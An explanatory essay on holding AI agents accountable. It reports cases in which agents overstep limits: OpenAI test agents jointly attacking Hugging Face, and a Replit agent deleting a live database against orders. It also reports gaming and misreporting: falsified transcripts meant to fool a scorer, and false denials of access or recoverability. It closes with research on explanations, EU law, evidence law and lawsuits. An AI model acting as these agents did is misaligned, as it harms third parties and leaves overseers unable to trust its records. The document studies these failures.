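The agents that joined the attack did not necessarily share the motive behind the project. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly took part. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would be useful to the group and were inclined to help their "peers". If asked why it had attacked Hugging Face, such an agent might truthfully have answered that it joined because other agents were taking part.

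The investigators believe that OpenAI never implemented the check the agents suspected. If so, agents could have passed with the flags they already had, and the hundreds that attacked another company were seeking information about a check that did not exist.

### Transcripts that the agents had altered

Some agents tried to change their transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in doing so. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained entries that an agent had falsified, though always on a small scale. That would be about 90 transcripts if the investigators evaluated all 1,300 or so.

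The agents showed no sign of trying to falsify their chains of thought, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Usually, as in the payroll case, the log of actions is solid evidence and the agent's reasons are doubtful. In these transcripts, however, the entry for an action could be false while the reasoning beside it openly discussed faking the record.

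A hash chain would not have prevented the false entries. By 13 July the agents had found no way to change old entries, but their new ones were false from the start, so the chain would have preserved them as written. Investigators need an independent record for such cases. The figure of 7 per cent can also include only the alterations that somebody recognised, since a flawless one would look like an ordinary entry.

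Whenever agents discussed altering transcripts in the reasoning the investigators saw, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. This may affect how harshly we judge the agents, but a false entry still misleads human readers.

The episode also bears on the argument that accountability works through anticipation. These agents did anticipate scrutiny, but many responded by trying to shape the record instead of changing their conduct. The prospect of a failing score also had some influence on them. Agents asked others to volunteer for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's own task, and looked for candidates with little left to lose. One recruiting agent argued that an agent already facing disqualification would suffer "NO scoring value loss". A penalty that an agent expects to suffer anyway can't restrain it further. The episode shows that the prospect of a bad score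 can shape what an agent does, but not that a bad score matters to an agent as disgrace matters to a person.

### AI models as investigators

Three people could not read over a thousand extremely long transcripts in a few weeks, so Wijk and colleagues had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". Their classifier was especially bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer directly from attempts to tamper with logs, so they merged the two categories. Merging them matters little in a chart of message topics, but it would be a serious weakness if someone had to decide which agents had falsified evidence.

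The material was also easy to misunderstand. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE", a term that appears throughout the messages, was a stage of one of the agents' large projects. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. Of 30 randomly chosen agents that they traced, nine had received assignments that originated with this organiser. Anyone who took PHASEONE for a project stage would have had trouble seeing that the agents had a coordinator.

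Their findings therefore deserve different amounts of trust. The number of messages is a fairly simple count. The estimate that about 60 per cent of messages and files related to the attack depends on a classifier, and the conclusion about motive depends on a good deal of interpretation, although several kinds of evidence support it. Altered transcripts are a further worry because the agents designed their false entries to convince a model that would read the transcript, and the same entries might also fool the models the investigators used. People can reduce this risk by reading a random sample themselves, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did when they discovered that their model was accepting far too many claims.

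The investigators depended on OpenAI as well. They took no payment but accepted free credits for running models, and estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, though their private report had contained over 100. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also admit that, while drafting, they had in mind that the report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. But when they complained that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more.

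Hugging Face bore the direct harm. The investigators could not find out why so many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, so there is no basis for calling it a punishment. They could establish much of what the agents had done, but their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies, or whether the company had answered properly for the agents' actions.

### A company officer answers for an agent

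Another incident, in June 2026, involved an OpenAI agent and the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI identified the incident in a retrospective review and sent an email about it in September. At a parliamentary hearing in October, an officer of the company, not the agent, answered the questions.

This is close to what Bryson recommends, with records as the account books and a person to answer for them. Like a new session of the agent, the officer had no memory of the events of June and had to rely on the review's findings. But a parliament can call an officer back and compare the new answers with the old ones. An officer can also promise that the company will change something, and will still be there when somebody asks whether it did.

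The arrangement is weakest before the hearing. About three months passed between the incident and the email, and the parliament couldn't ask about the incident until it had heard of it. OpenAI also carried out the review itself. The parliament could ask the officer how thorough the review was, but that is a poor substitute for an independent record like NewCore's, which existed before anyone at xAI had investigated.

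### Confessions that settled little

Even when an agent admits what it did, most of the questions can remain open. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database after he had told it to make no further changes. When he questioned it, it admitted the deletion and wrote that it had "panicked".

The agent's admission was true, but he could see for himself that the data was gone. Its explanation that it had panicked was of little use, because nobody could check whether anything in the model resembled panic, and a person might say the same after such a mistake. The agent also told him that he could not restore the database, but he tried and succeeded. If he had trusted the agent because it seemed candid, he might have given up on recoverable data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced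 that the company would separate test databases from live ones, a fix that did not depend on knowing why the agent had acted.

In a 2026 case, an agent admitted without prompting that it had leaked credentials. This was better conduct than waiting to be asked, and better than that of most of the coding agents in the field studies. An early admission lets the owner replace the credentials sooner, but the agent can't see whether anyone copied them in the meantime. The owner needs the access logs of the services that the credentials unlock to find that out.

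Developers have begun to treat such reporting as part of a model's performance. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version of its Astra model, fell short partly in how it told users about its work. A company that holds a model to this standard before release can catch false reports before a customer does. But the payroll manager can't learn from such a general statement how often the model's reports are wrong, or whether it would disclose that it had opened a file.

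### Incidents that nobody detects

These cases don't show how often agents take data without permission, or how often they deny it afterwards. The 31 requests came from two accounts at one company. NewCore saw check-ins on several more accounts and says the check-ins ran on every account until xAI added the switch. This is evidence of how common the check-ins were, but not of how often bots give false answers when asked about them. The experiments on denials can measure how often bots answer falsely, but only in the situations the experimenters set up.

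Even the extensive data on the Hugging Face attack can only be used to calculate rates within that incident. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but the investigators analysed only those that took part in the message board at some point. They found that most agents active on the board during the attack joined the attack, but they can't tell what share of all the agents would have joined if they had found the board, or whether those that never appeared there differed in some way.

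The publicly known cases are also unrepresentative. A false denial becomes news when somebody has a record that contradicts it, so successful denials go unreported. Cases in which an agent accurately admits what it did and its owner quickly fixes the problem usually go unreported too. It is impossible to tell from the known cases which of these two groups is larger.

If a company had used Grok Bot for the same five days without a gateway, then by NewCore's account the bot would have read the calendars and the email, and nothing in the owner's chat history would have shown it. Nobody would have had a reason to ask what the bot had done overnight, and anyone who did ask would probably have received the same answer and believed it.

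A company that keeps an independent record could fill part of this gap. It could pick sessions at random, even when it suspects nothing, ask the agent which services it had tried to reach, and compare the answers with the record. The agent gave a false answer to the employee's question at 17:38, and asking a few hundred similar questions would let the company estimate how often that happens.

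## What listeners and courts can do with a machine's account

When the payroll manager reads her agent's explanation, she has to decide whether to believe it and what to do next. Researchers have studied how people respond to explanations from machines, but mostly explanations of advice rather than misconduct. Courts and legislators have had to decide what people may demand to know about a machine's conduct and who must tell them.

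### Explanations and wrong answers

Explanations ought to help people catch errors, because a listener who sees a bad reason can reject the answer that rests on it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 people, most of whom had advice from an AI. Participants either judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive or answered questions from the American law school admission test. In earlier studies the AI had been much more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made them agree with it improved their scores. Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI did about as well as an unaided person, so people had to notice its mistakes to beat it. The AI got 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the test questions right.

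Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases that supported the recommendation. On the beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time without help, 89 per cent when they saw the recommendation and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation of the AI's choice. No kind of explanation, even one written by a human expert, made people significantly more accurate in any of the tasks than the recommendation and confidence alone.

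On the beer reviews and the test questions, explaining the AI's choice made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people would have caught most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews anyway, and so learned to distrust it. These readers had the whole review in front of them. The payroll manager is worse off, because she wasn't there when the agent opened the file.

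Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a similar experiment with answers from language models. They gave 308 people hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from a fictional model called Theta.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Would probably ask a follow-up question when it was wrong |
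|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

People who saw a bare answer agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers by less than five percentage points. The drop in the last column matters more for accountability. Only about a quarter of people said they would ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer with an explanation, compared with almost two thirds after a bare one. Bovens's second stage depends on somebody wanting to ask questions, and a well-written explanation seems to leave far fewer people wanting to.

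Sources worked better. On their own, they made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but didn't open them. Some of that difference may be because careful people are more likely to click. For the payroll manager, the equivalent of a source is a link from each claim in the agent's summary to the matching log entry, which would probably be more useful to her than a longer explanation.

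Contradictions also make people warier. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people accepted those answers 70 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for the nine with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by chance in three particular questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. This wariness offers little protection, because an agent can easily give a false account of what it did overnight without contradicting itself.

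Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably help people judge when to trust it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave participants chains of thought that contained errors, and found that trust depended mainly on whether people agreed with the model's conclusion, and that those who agreed more noticed fewer errors. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer both increased misplaced trust compared with no explanation. The traces also produced some of the highest rates of *appropriate* trust, so hiding them would have a drawback too.

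No study here asked people to judge an agent's account of its own misconduct. A manager who already suspects something will read such an account more sceptically than a paid participant answering a quiz question. But the results on agreement suggest that a manager who expects the agent to have behaved well is likely to accept weak reasons for believing that it did.

### Reasons without content

An explanation can influence people even when it contains little information. In a 1970s experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let someone go ahead of them. When the person had only a few pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed if given no reason, 94 per cent if given a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and 93 per cent if told "because I have to make copies", which gave them no new information.

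In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea with a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Afterwards, two of the ten people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of those who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones.

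For lunch the app recommended a salad. Nobody without an explanation chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

This result is only suggestive, because each group had just ten people, all with a background in IT, and Eiband and colleagues report their numbers without testing them for significance. The supposedly empty explanations also had some content. One promised "the best result" if the user followed the recommendation, and the four people who chose the salad after reading it said they wanted the best result. The mother had asked to avoid salad only if this didn't affect her diet much, so these four people may have made a sensible choice based on a false promise.

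An agent's explanation can be empty in the same way. "I accessed the payroll file because it was needed to complete the task" has the form of a reason, and a busy reader may accept it. The manager can test it by asking whether it would fit any file the agent might have opened. If it would, it doesn't explain why the agent opened this one.

### Whether explanations move the blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that a system can weaken accountability by explaining its decisions afterwards, even if people understand the explanation.

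One argument is that people blame others partly for acting on bad reasons, so a system that states its reasons starts to resemble something they could blame. It also seems more capable and more deliberate than a system that gives only a verdict. Some of the blame that its developers deserve may then go to the system, which cannot respond to it.

Blame can also shift to the person affected by the decision. Suppose a bank's system tells an applicant that it refused her loan because she lacked collateral. This seems to give her control over the result, so a second refusal may look like her own fault. But she may have no way of getting collateral, and she has no control over how the system weighs it. Lima and colleagues add that developers decide what the explanations contain, so a company that wants to avoid responsibility can choose explanations that emphasise the machine's part or the applicant's.

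With a language model, this could happen without anybody choosing it. The payroll agent draws its explanation mostly from the text in its context window, which includes the folder's access rights, the wording of the manager's request and the state of the staff directory, all of which are the customer's doing. The text contains little or nothing about how the vendor trained the model. An agent that honestly reports every cause it can find may therefore give an account in which the customer made all the mistakes.

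Three of the four researchers then tested part of the argument in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), which describes three studies with 1,153 participants in total. In one, 209 people read about a company whose AI system rejected a job applicant called Taylor. In different versions, the system gave no explanation, said that Taylor lacked experience, or said that it had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants rated how much blame the system, its developer and the company deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6.

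The explanation about experience did not significantly change anyone's share of the blame. The sexist explanation increased the blame on the developer and the company but not on the machine. In another of the studies, a hospital's system classified a woman with symptoms of a heart attack as a non-critical patient, and in some versions she died. Unfairness mattered most for how people judged the developer, and the death for how they judged the hospital. Both had only small effects on blame for the machine, which depended mainly on whether participants thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. Those who thought so blamed it about as much as they blamed the people involved.

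These results go against the first part of the 2022 argument, at least for systems that give one-sentence explanations. They also suggest that a revealing explanation can direct blame to the right place, since people blamed the developer more once they could see that the system discriminated. But the participants only read about a stranger and a system that printed a single line. None of them talked to an agent that writes "I panicked" and apologises in the first person, which invites blame more openly. The studies also didn't measure how much blame participants thought Taylor deserved, so they don't test the claim that explanations shift blame to the people who receive them.

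### Why people still need explanations

The best reply to Lima and colleagues is that a person can't challenge a decision without knowing what it was based on. Finale Doshi-Velez and colleagues argued this in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017). They consider an explanation useful if it answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors in a decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases had different results. A person with such an answer can point to a wrong fact or to a factor that should not have counted. The Houston teachers couldn't do this because they couldn't find out how an algorithm had scored them.

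They think explanations should be required only in some cases, because producing them takes effort and can reveal trade secrets. By their account, the law usually demands an explanation from a person only if the decision affected somebody else, there is some reason to suspect an error, and knowing about the error would be useful. They would hold AI systems to roughly the same standard for now. The payroll case meets all three conditions, because the employees' privacy was at stake, the agent had no permission to read the file, and the company can still change the agent's access.

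The two positions partly agree. Lima and colleagues accept that responsible use of such systems requires explanations, but they would prefer models that people can understand from the start, and rules that stop developers from escaping responsibility. The disagreement is mostly about what happens after an explanation is given. Lima and colleagues are right to worry if the company can send the employee an explanation and do nothing more, but an explanation leaves the employee better off if the company has to stand by it and correct any problems it reveals. It therefore matters who owes the explanation, which is a question for the law.

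### What European law lets people demand

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who could not get a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month. An automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her too great a risk. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to such automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Court had to interpret this phrase (case C-203/22).

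The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a form that she can understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. If the company objects that this would expose trade secrets, it has to show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against her interest in an explanation.

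The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible story composed afterwards. Suppose a phone company let an agent built on a language model approve or refuse contracts. If a customer asked why the agent had refused her, the company could not safely forward the agent's own answer, but it could rerun her application with different data. If the agent refused her in 90 of 100 runs at her real income and in 20 of 100 at an income €200 higher (invented numbers), the company could tell her that, which is close to the kind of information the Court had in mind.

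This ruling would not help the employees in the payroll case, because the agent read their salaries without deciding anything about them. A 2023 judgment involving the Finnish bank Pankki S is more useful. The Court held that people can find out from an organisation when and why its staff consulted their data, though usually not which member of staff did so. An employee could presumably ask her company the same about an agent. The company would need a log to tell her when the agent read her data, and it would be careless to rely on the agent's own explanation of why.

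The EU's AI Act adds duties to keep such logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The supplier and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An authority can demand the supplier's logs, but the people affected have no such right under these articles. Article 12 also doesn't require an independent record, so a log that the system could alter might satisfy its wording. Six months may be too short, because the owner of an agent like Grok Bot might first hear of its background activity a year later.

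Under Article 86, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision was based on the output of a high-risk system and had a legal or similarly significant effect on her. She has to ask the organisation that made the decision, not the system or its developer.

These rights and duties are arriving later than planned. The logging duties for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit were due in August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, so it is doubtful that anyone can use it much before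 the rules for those systems apply.

The payroll agent will probably never be high-risk in this sense. The Act's list includes systems that select job candidates, decide on promotion and dismissal, or monitor workers' performance, but not systems that count the staff in each department. The company using the agent would have to keep a good log for other reasons, either because it wants one or because data protection law expects it to look after salary data.

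### Why cross-examination does not transfer

Suppose an employee sues the company over the exposed salaries, and the company offers the agent's denial as evidence. If the denial came from a clerk, the employee's lawyer would cross-examine him. Common-law courts rely so heavily on cross-examination that they often exclude *hearsay*, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts, because nobody can question the speaker.

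American federal courts apply the hearsay rule only to statements by people. In 2015 a federal appeals court accepted a Google Earth image as evidence of where border agents had arrested a man. The program had automatically placed a marker at a set of coordinates, and the court reasoned that this was not hearsay because no person had made the assertion. That is reasonable for map coordinates, but it would be odd for a court to admit a chatbot's account of its own conduct because it had no human speaker, while excluding a neighbour's letter because nobody could question the neighbour.

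Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, identified this gap in *Machine Testimony* (2017), before chatbots could give such accounts. She was writing about devices and programs such as breath testers and software that interprets mixed DNA samples. She argues that a court relying on a machine's report trusts the machine much as it trusts a witness. The machine can mislead through its design, the data people enter, or a malfunction, and putting it on the witness stand would not expose these faults.

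A language model can reply to a lawyer's questions, but there are several reasons to doubt that this makes cross-examination possible. A witness swears an oath and can go to prison for perjury, while the agent has nothing to lose in the sense that the argument from sanction requires. The clerk in the witness box was present at the events, whereas the lawyer might be questioning a new session that has only read about them. Jurors also watch a witness for hesitation or discomfort. People are not very good at detecting lies this way, but an agent writes guesses as smoothly as facts, so jurors would not have even these cues.

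Leading questions are the biggest problem. Courts allow them in cross-examination because they expect a witness from the other side to resist, but a model may give whatever answer the question suggests. A skilled lawyer could draw a confession from it and the other side's lawyer could then draw a retraction, so its answers would depend more on the lawyers' questioning than on what happened to the payroll file.

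Roth therefore proposes substitutes. She would set standards for designing and operating such machines, and give the opposing party access to the machine before trial to run its own tests. She would have courts examine a machine's reliability much as they examine an expert's, and call the people who built or operated it as witnesses. She also considers special jury instructions and rules requiring other evidence to support the machine's.

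Cross-examination looks for four weaknesses in a witness, and each of them has a counterpart in the payroll case. The last column applies Roth's approach to an agent, which her article did not discuss:

| Possible weakness | How a lawyer tests the clerk | What a court could order for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | Asks what he stands to gain | Tests on sessions where the truth is known |
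| Faulty perception | Asks what he could see from his desk | The exact text that the model received |
| Faulty memory | Asks about details he ought to remember | The full transcript, to compare with any summary the agent used |
| Unclear language | Asks him to say it again in other words | Narrow questions, with answers that an expert compares with the log |

In some respects the agent is easier to test than the clerk, because the lawyer's expert can rerun the questioning and have another program examine the same material. In a New York murder case that went to trial in 2016, one DNA program linked the defendant to a sample from the victim, while another found the sample inconclusive. That disagreement revealed more about each program than questioning could have. But these tests require access to the model, the instructions and the logs, which the vendor controls. Even if a court orders access,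 a small claimant may not be able to pay for the tests.

American rule-makers have proposed something narrower than Roth's list. Under a draft Federal Rule of Evidence 707, a party that offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness would have to show that the evidence meets the standard for expert testimony. It would have to rest on sufficient facts or data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The rule would exempt simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the draft in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. On the normal timetable for amendments, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

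Even then, the draft rule might not cover the payroll agent's denial. It applies only to evidence that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. "This DNA matches the defendant's" would qualify, but a clerk could say "I did not open the file" without being an expert. The company might therefore argue that the rule doesn't apply to its agent's answer. The better objection to such evidence is Roth's more general one, that nobody should rely on a machine's answer without evidence of how often it answers that kind of question correctly.

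### A chatbot's words and an airline's money

Courts have had less trouble deciding who is responsible for what a machine tells people. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not give the reduction after the trip, and another page of its website said so. When Air Canada refused to refund the difference, Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

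In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one page against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

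The decision's reasoning should also apply to an agent's false report of its own actions, although a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts and the chatbot had misstated a policy rather than its own conduct. If a company lets its agent answer customers' questions about what it did with their data, and the agent wrongly tells a customer that it never touched hers, she can argue that the company misinformed her. She would still have to prove that the answer was false and that relying on it caused her a loss. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and a published policy that contradicted it, but someone who asks an agent about its past actions may have only the agent's reply as evidence.

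The decision also gives some support to the idea that a company can vouch for a machine's words. Nobody at Air Canada had checked the chatbot's answer, but the airline had to pay as if an employee had given it. Companies that expect to pay for their agents' false statements have a reason to connect those agents to the log, or to make them answer "I don't know."

### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties not yet identified. None of the roughly 700 agents that took part is a defendant, and the complaint refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". Attorney General Rob Bonta told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off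 the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

The state alleges that OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law, in part by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models, and that the testing was a public nuisance. Its main factual argument is that the attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI knew the models could behave destructively and deceptively, tested them in an environment with known kinds of flaws, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. If a court agrees, there is no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, because the company could have predicted and controlled the danger.

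The agents' motives hardly matter to this argument. Wijk and colleagues spent much of their investigation working out that the agents were trying to learn about the scorer, but OpenAI would be no less responsible if the agents had been trying to get the answer keys. The relevant question in this lawsuit is why OpenAI ran the tests as it did. The agents' transcripts are still relevant because they may show what the company could have noticed if it had read them in time.

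Much of the complaint is about OpenAI's own failure to give an account. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide details of all the incidents. In response to subpoenas, it allegedly sent blog posts, redacted messages and "just a smattering of publicly available information". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures Following Hugging* notes that these cases are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. Another incident in the suit involves Australian government websites. An OpenAI officer had already answered questions on that subject in the Australian parliament.

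OpenAI disputes this account. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, its spokesman Drew Pusateri describes "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models did. He says that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that OpenAI has engaged constructively with the Attorney General. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

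The state wants the court to order changes and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If each of the 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the two companies would owe $400,000 between them, too little to deter a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted every customer who received a misleading statement. Orders about how OpenAI may test its models would probably have more effect than either penalty.

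If the case goes to trial, California's lawyers can question OpenAI's engineers and managers under oath about what they knew in the weeks before the attack. The court will depend largely on logs and transcripts from OpenAI's own systems to establish what the agents did, and the agents falsified entries in some of those transcripts.
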